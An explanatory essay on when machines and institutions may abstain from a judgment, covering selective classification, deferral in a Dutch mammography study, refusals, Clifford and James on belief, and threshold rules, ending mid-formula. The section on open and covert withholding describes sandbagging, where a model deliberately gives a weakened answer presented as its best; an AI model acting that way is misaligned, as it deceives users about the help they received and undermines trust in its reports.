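# When AI systems and institutions may withhold a judgment, and who bears the costs

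## What does it mean for a person, an institution or a machine to abstain?

To abstain is to decline to give a judgment, or some help, that someone has asked for. People and institutions often abstain. A doctor with conflicting test results puts off the diagnosis, a court holds that a dispute lies outside its jurisdiction, and an auditor disclaims any opinion on a company's accounts. Computer scientists have worked on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) with an option to give no answer since at least 1970. The chatbots of the 2020s routinely decline requests, sometimes because the model has no good answer and sometimes because the company that runs it does not want to supply one. Using one word for all these cases causes some confusion, because the reasons that excuse a doctor who can't tell yet do not excuse a company that hides an answer it has.

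Breast screening is a simple case for introducing the definitions. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues studied how much of that work a machine could take over. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the arrangement they tested on scans taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. An AI model estimates the probability of malignancy for every scan and how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the system reports the scan as normal if the probability is below a cutoff, and the programme calls the woman back for tests if it is above. When the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the scan as usual. The researchers set the cutoffs on half of 41,469 exams and tested them on the other half. The model settled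 38% of the scans alone, with 23.6 recalls and 6.6 cancers found per thousand, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under double reading.

When the system sends a scan on, it abstains by deferring, which means handing the case to someone else to decide. A deferral needs a recipient. If the hospital is short of radiologists and nobody opens the file, the woman gets the default outcome, which is whatever happens to a case that nobody decides. In screening, that means no recall. To her, this looks just like a normal result, although nobody has judged her scan to be normal.

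The Dutch system never refuses and has no fallback, but it could have both. To refuse is to abstain because answering seems harmful or forbidden, whatever the quality of the evidence. For example, the manufacturer might block readings for an age group that its licence does not cover. A fallback passes the blocked request to another model, usually a less capable one, which answers instead.

These arrangements can all be described with nearly the same formula. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines an abstaining system by a predictor *f* and a selection function *g*, which takes the input *x*. If *g*(*x*) = 1, the system outputs *f*(*x*); otherwise it abstains. If the system passes the case to a human expert instead of abstaining, the formula describes deferral. If it passes the case to a second model, the formula describes dynamic model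 selection. In the paper's example, a cheap model handles most cases and passes the difficult ones to an expensive model. A chatbot's fallback usually works the other way, sending the request from a more expensive model to a cheaper one. Both fit the same formula, so the formula alone cannot show whether the person gained or lost by the handover.

### Hedging and probabilities

A radiologist who hedges by writing "probably benign" has still given an answer. She has committed herself less firmly than usual, but colleagues can hold her to it later. A probability is also an answer, to the question of how likely cancer is. In *Abstaining machine learning*, the philosopher Daniela Schuster (2025) starts from a question with a set of defined answers, such as malignant or benign for a tumour. On her account, a system abstains when its response picks none of them. A bare probability doesn't quite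 fit this test because it picks neither answer, but it becomes one of them when someone applies a cutoff.

The Dutch results show why a malignancy score alone cannot determine when a system should abstain. The model gave a 67-year-old woman's scan a score of 40, which on its own would have meant no recall. But the uncertainty estimate was 0.86, high enough to send the scan to radiologists, and both radiologists in the original screening had recommended recall. She had an invasive cancer. The uncertainty estimate can also fail to flag a cancer. A 52-year-old woman's scan scored 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the system would have reported it as normal. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread out of the milk ducts. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under the hybrid arrangement.

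Some definitions of abstention are broader than Schuster's. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty, giving conflicting conclusions and answering with a cautious disclaimer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), also uses a broad definition. Its automated judge is instructed to count an agent as abstaining if it gives a warning, asks a clarifying question, or finishes the safe part of a task and blocks the rest. This makes some sense for agents, since one that drafts an invoice but will not pay from an account it cannot verify has abstained from paying. But a model that adds a disclaimer to a full answer has not withheld anything, and a definition that counts disclaimers gives it the same credit as a model that declines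 to answer. Abstention rates from studies that define the word differently are not comparable.

### Grounds for abstaining

The Dutch system passes a scan on because its evidence is too weak. To justify that, a hospital must show that the model does worse on the scans it passes on than on those it keeps, and that the next reader reads the passed-on scans better than the model does. The study directly supports the first point. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with cancer above a random scan without, was 0.96 where it was certain and 0.87 where it was not (1 is perfect, 0.5 is a coin toss). A sharper image might remove this reason for passing a scan on.

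An ultrasound operator may have to withhold a finding even when sure of it. India's *Pre-conception and Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act, 1994* forbids anyone to tell a pregnant woman or her relatives the sex of the foetus "by words, signs, or in any other manner" (section 5(2), as reproduced in Lawgist's *Written consent of pregnant woman*). The reason is the harm that telling could lead to, so clearer images would, if anything, strengthen the case for silence. Anyone who defends this refusal has to show what follows from telling and that silence prevents it, and figures on the accuracy of ultrasound can't establish either.

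A system may also abstain because it lacks the authority to decide. Verboom noted that in practice the AI alone would have decided about 19% of the recalls, and that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She suggested that radiologists might also review the AI's confident recalls. The system would then hand over a clear result, even though the evidence was sound and the finding would harm nobody, because patients have not agreed to let a machine decide. This justification rests on mandate and consent, so it would hold even if the machine were proven to read scans better than the radiologists do.

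Technical work tends to blend these grounds. Wen and colleagues score each request from 0 to 1 on whether it has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the request and response fit human values. If any score is zero, the system abstains fully. Otherwise, a function chosen by the designer combines the scores into a single degree of abstention. The scheme has no score for authority, and once the scores are combined, the person who made the request cannot tell whether to bring better evidence or dispute the harm. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes informed abstention, which is more useful for agents. The agent pauses before its next action because a specific condition has failed (a missing input, a state it cannot verify, an absent authorisation), and that condition determines whether it asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the case over.

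The reason a machine abstains also affects who may overrule it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) considers robots that decline commands. Nobody can overrule a robot that fails to bring a sandwich because the house has no food. A user may overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects people nearby, since they cannot consent to the risk as the user can. Refusals on ethical or legal grounds can also be overruled, after a structured argument and if the user accepts liability. That last rule looks wrong as it stands. One of the paper's own examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, and the people on the mailing list have not consented to the risk either. The scheme works only if whoever applies it first checks whether an unethical order also endangers third parties.

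### Open and covert

An abstention is open when the person it affects learns of it at the time. Withholding is covert when that person goes on believing they have had the judgment or the help in full. In the examples so far, the woman in the screening programme knows, or could find out, where she stands. The withholding would be covert if the system could not read her scan with any confidence, did not pass it on, and generated a letter that read "no abnormality found".

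The philosopher of language H. P. Grice drew much the same distinction for conversation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Speakers ordinarily presume that the other party is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the exchange requires. A speaker who is unwilling can opt out openly, as in Grice's example, "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." A speaker who quietly violates the requirement is liable to mislead, because the hearer still assumes cooperation, takes the answer as complete and stops asking. Grice thought that help works the same way. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the assistant to hand over four. If the assistant openly keeps two back, the mechanic knows to get them from a shop, but if the assistant hands over two as though that were all, the car may fall apart on the road. Covert withholding therefore tends to deprive a person of other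 sources as well as the one that withheld.

AI products can fall at several points between these ends. In a stated refusal, the chatbot declines and the user knows it. A labelled fallback is nearly as open, because the user can see from a notice that a weaker model answered, and can discount the answer or take the question elsewhere. Without the notice, the fallback is covert. The answer may still be the weaker model's best and contain no deliberate falsehood, but the user has a false belief about what produced it. On an easy question, that may do no harm. At the covert end is the deliberately weakened answer, which AI researchers call sandbagging, where the model could do better but its output appears to be its best.

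Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, rules out sandbagging. A passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and that when it declines it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". The same passage says Claude need not give its reasons. A refusal therefore counts as open if Claude makes clear that it is withholding help, though the user may not learn why.

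Recording an abstention in an internal log does not make it open either. *Designing for Doubt* asks for a record that deployment teams and overseers can audit, but the user may never see it. Researchers can also miss hidden abstentions. Wen and colleagues class ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. That is reasonable when it happens by accident, but a deliberate evasion can look identical in a transcript, and a researcher using their definition would record it as incompetence.

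### Schuster's types of abstaining machine

Schuster asks whether a machine that abstains does anything like what a person does in suspending judgment. Philosophers usually treat suspended judgment as a third attitude to a question, alongside belief and disbelief. She examines classifiers that abstain because of uncertainty, and sorts them by why they abstain and how designers build in the option.

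A classifier may abstain because an input is an outlier or because it is ambiguous. An outlier is an input unlike the training data, such as a cat shown to a classifier for dog breeds. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training set. An ambiguous input fits two or more classes at once. Schuster matches these reasons to two ways in which a person can be justified in suspending judgment. Outlier abstention corresponds to having a positive reason to suspend. Someone asked whether a given ticket will win a fair lottery has such a reason, because the outcome is a matter of chance. Ambiguity abstention corresponds to what Schuster calls a privative justification, where a person lacks sufficient reason to believe either side, as when the evidence is evenly balanced.

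In an attached system, a separate component called the rejector handles abstention. It can run before the predictor and screen out unusual inputs, or run afterwards and release an answer only if its certainty meets a threshold, as in the Dutch system. In a merged system, a single model learns "abstain" as one of its outputs. The designer can teach this through labels, by marking blurred images "abstain" in the training data, or leave the labels alone and change the penalties. For example, the penalty might be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.2 for abstaining, whatever the truth is. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so abstaining has the lower expected penalty whenever *p* is below 0.8.

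| Type of system | How the abstention arises | Resemblance to suspended judgment, for Schuster |
|---|---|---|
| Attached, before prediction | A filter stops the input | None: it addresses a different question |
| Attached, after prediction | A check blocks a finished answer | None: the model has already answered |
| Merged, labelled | The model learns from examples marked "abstain" | Like holding that the question has no settled answer |
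| Merged, unlabelled | The model learns that a likely error costs more than abstaining | Like being unable to tell on the present evidence |

Schuster objects that an attached system still gives an ordinary answer to the question "malignant or benign?", while its rejector answers a different question, "is that answer certain enough?" A person who suspends judgment, by contrast, is undecided about the tumour itself. She concedes that labelled training also has a weakness, because the model learns "abstain" as one more defined answer, exactly as it learns "malignant".

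She prefers merged systems partly because they can offer better explanations. An attached system can report little more than that its certainty fell below the threshold. She cites Thulasidasan and colleagues, who scrambled the labels on a tenth of their training images and put a smudge on each of those. The model learned to abstain on smudged images, and heat maps highlighted the smudge as the deciding feature. When they scrambled the labels of all the monkey pictures instead, the heat maps highlighted the monkeys' features. Even this richer explanation is limited, since a heat map of a monkey's face does not show that the model abstained because the researchers had scrambled the labels.

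A bigger reservation is that Schuster's ranking fits only one of the grounds for abstaining. The operator who will not disclose the sex of a foetus has a firm opinion and a rule against voicing it, so she has not suspended judgment. Refusing and deferring on grounds of authority each require answering a second question: "may I tell her this?" for a refusal, and "is it mine to decide?" for a deferral. Both call for a separate check, which Schuster's comparison counts against attached systems. If a designer folded the prohibition into the classifier as one more learned label, the machine's "abstain" might mean "can't tell" or "won't tell", with no reliable way to separate them afterwards.

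The way a system is built also affects what there is to disclose. When a check runs after the prediction, the system has already produced an answer, which a patient or a court could ask to see. For the 67-year-old woman, that answer was "no recall". A merged system that abstains has at most some scores for the rival answers. It is therefore fair to say that a merged system "could not decide", but slightly misleading to say so of the Dutch system, which had already produced an answer.

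A separate check can itself be wrong. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers whether an agent's doubts about its own reasoning should override its conclusions. It presents a defence of obeying the check even though it can be wrong, and finds essentially the same argument in the work of the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. An agent that cannot tell sound warnings from misleading ones can only heed them all or ignore them all, and heeding them works better overall if most warnings are right. This argument supports the general policy but doesn't settle what is right in a particular case. It also covers only false alarms, whereas the check on the 52-year-old woman's scan failed to give a warning when it should have.

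## When is withholding a judgment better than giving one?

Schuster's comparison between machines and people assumes that suspending judgment is sometimes right, but philosophers have disagreed about when. A radiologist who cannot tell whether a shadow is cancer can go wrong by giving an answer the image does not support, or by withholding judgment so long that the delay harms the patient. Two Victorian essayists, both writing largely with religious belief in mind, disagreed about which mistake is worse.

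### Clifford's shipowner and James's forced choice

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old and was not very well built, and he suspects that he ought to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he acquired that belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since what matters is whether his evidence gave him a right to his belief. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient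 evidence."

Clifford agrees that an owner who is convinced his ship is sound still has a duty to investigate. One might therefore fault the owner only for failing to have her inspected, and not for his belief. But Clifford doubts that a convinced man would investigate properly, because nobody who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, can inquire as fairly as someone in real doubt. He says that a person should "have no time to believe" if he is too busy to study the question.

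That reply makes the duty to inquire conditional. People need not investigate everything, but they must not believe what they have not investigated. If the shipowner suspends judgment but lets the ship sail anyway, the same people drown, so Clifford's rule helps the passengers only if the owner's doubt leads him to keep the ship in port.

Clifford's other example is about islanders who publicly accuse a religious group of stealing children. A commission clears the accused, using evidence the accusers could easily have found themselves. In both examples more evidence was available, though the shipowner would have had to pay for it, and a short delay would have done little harm. Clifford's rule looks most convincing in cases like these.

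In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James calls a choice between two hypotheses an option. An option is forced when there is no way to avoid choosing. Accepting a truth or going without it is forced, but taking an umbrella or leaving it behind is not, because one can stay at home. An option is living if both hypotheses have some appeal to the person, and momentous if the chance is unlikely to come again, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. When an option has all three features and the intellect cannot settle it, James says that our "passional nature" may and must decide it. He argues that leaving the question open is also a passional decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. He compares the sceptic to a man who will not propose to a woman until he is sure she will prove an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had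 married someone else.

James also separates the rule to believe what is true from the rule to avoid believing what is false, which are easy to confuse. A person who believes nothing has no false beliefs, but no true ones either. James thought Clifford cared only about avoiding error, and compared this to a general keeping his soldiers out of battle forever to spare them a wound.

The permission James gives is fairly narrow. He agrees with Clifford about most of science. Having a theory of X-rays made no difference to most people in 1896, so they could wait for the evidence. He also lets passion decide only where the intellect can't, so a radiologist may not follow her hopes when a biopsy would settle the matter. He thinks law courts are different from science. A judge must decide on the best evidence available at the time, partly because judges make law as well as ascertain it, and partly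 because most disputes need to be settled.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate believing from acting. James measures belief by willingness to act, but Clifford says we often have a duty "to act upon probabilities" when the evidence does not justify belief, because acting is how we get better evidence. So a doctor who follows Clifford can start a treatment while still undecided about the diagnosis.

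This doesn't answer all of James's argument, because some goods depend on belief. People who demand proof that they are liked before showing any warmth seldom make friends. A few robbers can loot a whole train because no passenger trusts the others to join him in resisting. But the judgments people want from courts, auditors and classifiers are rarely like this. A radiologist's belief, for example, doesn't change whether a tumour is there. James's point about leaving a question open does apply to these judgments, because an undecided case still has an outcome, and whoever leaves it undecided has accepted the risk of that outcome.

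### Is there a duty to keep looking?

Clifford says it is "never lawful to stifle a doubt", which sounds like a duty to keep inquiring forever. Whether someone who suspends judgment has such a duty depends partly on what suspending judgment is, which philosophers still disagree about.

In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Jane Friedman (2017) argues that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. Friedman treats suspended judgment as an attitude towards a question, much like curiosity. Lacking a belief is not enough, since rocks lack beliefs too. A person who suspends judgment aims to answer the question and is at least slightly alert to information that bears on it.

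Friedman argues for the two halves of this claim separately. To show that inquiring involves suspending, she points out how odd it is to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won." People do sometimes wonder about things they know. Someone might spend twenty minutes wondering where their keys are when they know, but have temporarily forgotten, that they left them in a tennis bag. Still, something has gone wrong, and Friedman explains that the person is treating a question as open when they already know the answer. She argues that treating a question as open just is suspending judgment.

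She is more tentative about the other half of her claim, that suspending judgment involves inquiring. Once someone learns that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, it makes no sense to investigate its colour or to suspend judgment about it. She also appeals to the ordinary meaning of "suspend". Officials suspend a match for rain when they plan to resume it, and otherwise they cancel it.

This view doesn't always require an active search. Friedman imagines a detective who has followed every lead on how a thief got out of a building and can think of nothing else to try. She can go on suspending judgment without doing anything further, because she is still curious and the question is still open for her. So the duty is mainly to stay receptive to new evidence. Whether to search actively depends on how much the answer matters and whether a search has any chance of finding it. By this standard, an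 office that announces it is reserving judgment, then archives the file where no new evidence will reach it, has dropped the question.

In *Committing to Indecision* (2024), Verena Wagner allows that people can suspend judgment after they have finished inquiring. She distinguishes being undecided, which requires no commitment, from suspending judgment, which is the act of committing oneself to indecision. She calls one form of this agnostic suspension. Her example is Agnes, a physicist who has spent decades studying what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. Agnes concludes that science will never establish the answer, treats her indecision as the result of her inquiry, and closes the question.

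Another character, Jane, is a juror who already leans towards a guilty verdict after hearing the first of four witnesses. She commits to staying undecided until all four have testified, because deciding now would bias how she hears the rest. This is precautionary suspension, and her reason for it is close to Clifford's worry about the convinced investigator.

Wagner adds a third kind of suspended judgment, using the example of a lay judge who has heard an illegally obtained recording. The judge still believes what he heard, but he inquires into the defendant's guilt as though he didn't believe it. Flamini (2024) also argues that a person can suspend judgment on something while believing it. So a court can keep a fact out of its reasoning even when no judge doubts it.

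Jane needs a definite condition for ending her suspension of judgment, such as the arrival of evidence or a date by which someone has to act. She should end it sooner if overwhelming evidence turns up early. Agnes doesn't need to keep searching, but she should reopen the question if something undermines her reason for closing it, such as a new theory suddenly winning over a sceptical colleague.

Wagner accepts that when the stakes are high, a person can be right to be undecided but wrong to stop inquiring. The fault is then in how the person conducted the inquiry. This seems to me the most useful part of Wagner's account for judging institutions.

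"We cannot tell" may be a poor excuse, even when it is true, if the institution could easily have found out and a lot depended on the answer.

Friedman and Wagner disagree about whether Agnes is still suspending judgment, but anyone who needs an answer from her mostly needs to know whether she has closed the question. They can wait if she is still working on it, but should ask somebody else if she has closed it.

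Matthew McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, takes the word "suspend" more literally. To suspend judgment is to put it off, as a child puts off eating a cake to have it later, with the aim of judging once some condition holds. Someone who thinks briefly about a question, finds that she doesn't know, and doesn't care has only refrained from judging. McGrath points out that people can suspend judgment for bad reasons and deserve blame for it. His example is a politician who suspends judgment on climate change so as not to feel pressure to act against his donors' wishes. The politician doesn't break Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence, so explaining what is wrong with his abstention requires looking at the harm it does.

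### How much evidence is enough?

Clifford's rule also depends on what counts as sufficient evidence. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone cannot settle this, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses that the evidence never makes certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

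Suppose that accepting a false hypothesis does harm *a*, rejecting a true one does harm *b*, and the hypothesis has probability *p* of being true. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* from accepting it and *pb* from rejecting it, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). To take invented figures, if passing a poisonous drug does 1,000 units of harm and throwing away a safe one does 10, the chemist should be just over 99% sure before passing it. If both mistakes about the buckles do 10 units of harm, any probability above 50% is enough. Designers can set a classifier's confidence threshold by similar reasoning. The experiment provides *p*, but someone has to choose *a* and *b*, and those are value judgments.

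Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, then accepting them is not the scientist's job. Scientists, he argued, should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to other people. This helps when several people will use the same finding. On the figures above, a drug that is 98% likely to be safe should not go to patients, but it might be fine for a factory that only wants to test its packaging machine. A chemist who declares the drug "safe" or "unsafe" will serve one of these users badly, but both can use the 98% figure.

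If Jeffrey is right, it's hard to see why an expert should ever abstain for lack of evidence. Weak evidence just means a less decisive probability, and the expert can report that. I think this objection

 is about half right. An expert who declines to give a verdict should usually still pass on the probability, because silence throws away information that somebody could use.

But somebody still has to make the decision. Jeffrey's scientist has only deferred it, and a judge can't say that the defendant is 70% likely to be liable and end the case without a ruling.

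The probability can also be too unreliable to report. Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what it is. A defender of Jeffrey could say that being 98% confident is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. That seems fair for a private opinion but less convincing for a published figure that other people will rely on, since someone has to decide that the figure is good enough to publish. In the Dutch screening study, reporting the 67-year-old woman's score without its uncertainty warning would have misled her doctors.

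In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but tries to repair it, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Steele concludes that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments.

Jeffrey's reply, that one can give a probability instead of a verdict, doesn't work against refusals, because the probability can reveal what the refusal is meant to withhold. An ultrasound operator in India who tells a couple that the foetus is "95% likely to be a girl" has told them what the law forbids her to tell. A probability alone also doesn't show whether it would be worth waiting for more evidence, which is often what the person most needs to know.

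### What waiting is worth

Suppose two patients each have a 0.3 probability of having a disease. One has had every useful test, and the other has a definitive test result due on Thursday. Only the second patient has a reason to wait. McGrath discusses a similar case, in which a patient has suspicious spots on the skin. Earlier spots turned out to be benign, so there is good reason to think these are too, but the doctor has ordered a test that will settle the matter in a few days. The pending result is a good reason to put off judging, even though it doesn't make the present evidence any weaker.

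How strong the reason is for withholding a judgment depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose leaving a disease untreated does 100 units of harm, treating a healthy person does 20, and making the right choice does none.

| Choice | Loss if ill (probability 0.3) | Loss if healthy (probability 0.7) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 0 | 30 |
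| Wait for a perfect test | Cost of delay | Cost of delay | Cost of delay |

If the doctor has to choose today, she should treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. Waiting for the perfect test is better only if the total loss from the delay and the test is less than 14. By the formula above, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is over 20/120, or one in six. A probability of 0.3 easily justifies treatment, though it is far too low to justify believing that the patient is ill. A doctor who says nothing because she has "insufficient evidence" of disease is applying the standard for belief to a decision about treatment.

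Needless treatment also harms some patients more than others. For a patient whose loss from needless treatment would be 60, the average loss is 42 with treatment and still 30 without it, so this patient should decline treatment on the same evidence. This supports Jeffrey's view that the doctor should report the probability, because the patient could not tell from a recommendation alone whose losses the doctor had used.

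Waiting for a test is most valuable when the choice between treating and not treating is evenly balanced, which may not be when the diagnosis is most uncertain. Here the choice is balanced at a probability of one in six, where a perfect test is worth nearly 17. At 0.5, where the diagnosis is most uncertain, the test is worth 10. At 0.9, treating now loses only 2, so the test can be worth no more than 2.

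Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers the value of waiting for them. If the original patient's test gives the right result for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, acting on its results loses 4.4 on average, so the test is worth waiting for only if the delay adds a loss of less than 9.6. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a negative result still leaves a 22% probability of disease. That is above one in six, so the doctor would treat whatever the result was, and she gains nothing by waiting. An institution likewise gains nothing by commissioning another report before it decides if no finding in the report could change what it does.

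A doctor can sometimes start treatment before she decides on a diagnosis. Suppose she can treat the patient today and stop on Thursday if the perfect test is negative, and that these few days of needless treatment cause a healthy patient a loss of 3. The average loss is then 2.1, so treating now is better than waiting if the average loss from the delay would be more than 2.1. She treats the patient while withholding the diagnosis, which is roughly what Clifford meant by acting on probabilities.

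Now suppose that there is no test to come, and the doctor simply declines to say whether the patient should have treatment. If the clinic treats only on a doctor's recommendation, the patient goes untreated and loses 30 on average, over twice the loss from treating at once. If the clinic treats everyone unless a doctor objects, the same silence loses 14. The doctor knows and does the same thing in both clinics, and only the default outcome is different. (These sums count harm from not treating as equal to harm from treating, which some moral views would dispute.)

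When the evidence is weak, withholding a judgment tends to be better than giving one if it is possible to get more evidence that might change the decision, that evidence is well worth the delay, and the default outcome is tolerable in the meantime. Jane the juror meets all three conditions. Three witnesses have yet to testify, waiting for them does little harm, and nobody convicts the defendant while she waits. The shipowner meets the conditions only if the ship stays in port. The man who wants proof that his bride will be an angel does not meet the first condition, because no inquiry could give him that proof, and he may lose her while he waits.

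Agnes the physicist is right to withhold judgment about what happened before the Big Bang, even though she expects no more evidence, because nobody's treatment or liberty depends on the answer. People can leave a question open indefinitely when the default outcome is harmless. But there is no reason to wait for even a perfect test result if the patient will die untreated before it arrives.

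## How is a machine designed to abstain?

A machine that reads thousands of scans needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for which ones it will answer, whereas a doctor can weigh each patient's test results against the harm of delay. Designing that rule mostly means choosing a score for the machine's confidence and a cutoff for that score.

Such a machine again consists of a predictor *f* and a selection function *g*, which is 1 when the machine answers and 0 when it abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure such a system by two numbers:

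coverage: φ = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk: *R* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / φ

Here E is the average over the cases the system will receive, *y* is the right answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is therefore the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. If a system receives 1,000 scans, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The Dutch screening system had a coverage of 38%.

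A system can achieve a low selective risk by answering only the few easiest cases, so selective risk has to be read together with coverage, the share of cases the system answers. Even together, the two measures leave out errors on the cases it passes on. If the system answers 800 of 1,000 scans with a 5% error rate and radiologists misread 30 of the other 200, the hospital's overall error rate is 7%.

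### Chow's rule

Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, trace selective prediction back to two papers by C. K. Chow, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule starts from the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, an abstention costs *A* and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine has probability *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. It should answer when that is no more than *A*, which means when

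*p* ≥ 1 − *A*/*L*.

With *L* = 100 and *A* = 10, the threshold is 0.90. At *p* = 0.95, the expected loss is 5 for answering and 10 for abstaining, so the machine answers. At *p* = 0.85, the expected loss for answering is 15, so the machine abstains. The classifier in the first section, which had a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, followed the same rule with *L* = 1.

On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so a machine never gains by abstaining if *A* is at least half of *L*. The rule also requires *p* to match how often the machine is right. If the machine is right only 80% of the time when its score is 0.95, it will answer many cases where it should abstain.

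The main difficulty is estimating *A*, the cost of abstaining, which textbook examples treat as a constant. Suppose a human takes over whenever the machine abstains, handling each case costs 5, and the human errs 8% of the time. An abstention then costs 5 + 0.08 × 100 = 13, and the threshold falls to 0.87. The human probably errs more often on cases that are hard for the machine, which would raise *A* further. With a 20% error rate on those cases, *A* is 25, and the machine should answer whenever *p* is at least 0.75.

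If nobody takes over, *A* is the cost of the default outcome, which in breast screening is no recall. If either mistake still costs 100 and a scan has an 80% chance of showing cancer, recalling the woman costs 20 on average and abstaining costs 80. If the chance of cancer is 20%, abstaining costs 20, the same as reporting the scan as normal. So when nobody reads the scans that the machine passes on, abstaining is never better than the machine's best answer, and it is much worse for the women who most need a recall. The right threshold therefore changes if a hospital loses its radiologists, even if the software stays the same.

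Some mistakes are also usually worse than others, so a machine may need to be more certain for one decision than for another. Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1,000, a needless recall as 40 and a radiologist's reading as 20 (all invented figures). Reporting a scan as normal then has a lower expected loss than passing it to a radiologist only if the chance of cancer is below 2%. Recalling the woman at once has a lower expected loss than passing the scan on only if the chance is above 50%. The machine passes on every scan in between.

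### The risk-coverage curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that designers often can't meaningfully quantify these costs, for example when a car's autopilot hands control back to the driver. They instead fix an acceptable error rate and then answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

To see which combinations of coverage and error rate are available, a designer runs the model on labelled cases that were not in its training data and records its answer and confidence for each. She sorts the cases from most to least confident, then adds them one at a time, calculating the coverage and error rate after each addition. Plotting error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and each point on it corresponds to one confidence cutoff.

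Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on three standard collections of photographs, which a neural network sorts into 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 100 classes (CIFAR-100) or 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

| Highest error rate allowed | Coverage, CIFAR-10 | Coverage, CIFAR-100 | Coverage, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | all | 60% | 65% |
| 25% | all | 88% | 96% |

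The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of all images, so it met the looser error limits without abstaining. On the harder collections, networks had to abstain on many images to keep errors low. The ImageNet network got a quarter of its answers wrong when it answered nearly everything, and to get almost none wrong it could answer only a quarter of the images.

The curve depends on the confidence score as much as on the model. A network of this kind gives each class a number between 0 and 1, and the simplest score is the largest of these numbers. A more elaborate score comes from running the network many times with some of its units switched off at random, and measuring how much the result varies. On the two CIFAR collections, the scores did about equally well. On ImageNet, with the same network and 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% using the simple score and more than 20% using the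 elaborate one.

Only the order of the scores matters for the curve. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the designer would still add the cases in the same order. Chow's rule also depends on the scores' values, because it compares them with a cost. Sarkar and colleagues note that the largest class probability is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain if the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

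That result assumes a fixed list of answers. A program that writes captions for photographs can produce any sentence, and two quite different sentences may both be right, so there is no list to divide the probability among. Sarkar and colleagues instead use a second model to score how well a caption fits its image. They found this score unstable by itself, so they look up similar images in a reference collection, average the captions attached to them, and compare the new caption with that average. This doesn't require retraining the model that wrote the caption, so it can be used when a company sells access to a model but keeps the model private.

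### Thresholds with a guarantee

A cutoff that gave 2% errors on past cases may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore calculate how bad the true error rate could plausibly be. The designer picks a target, such as 2%, and a small probability δ of missing it. The method tries a cutoff and counts the mistakes *k* among the *n* labelled cases above it. It then finds the error rate *b* at which so few mistakes would occur with probability only δ:

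Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ

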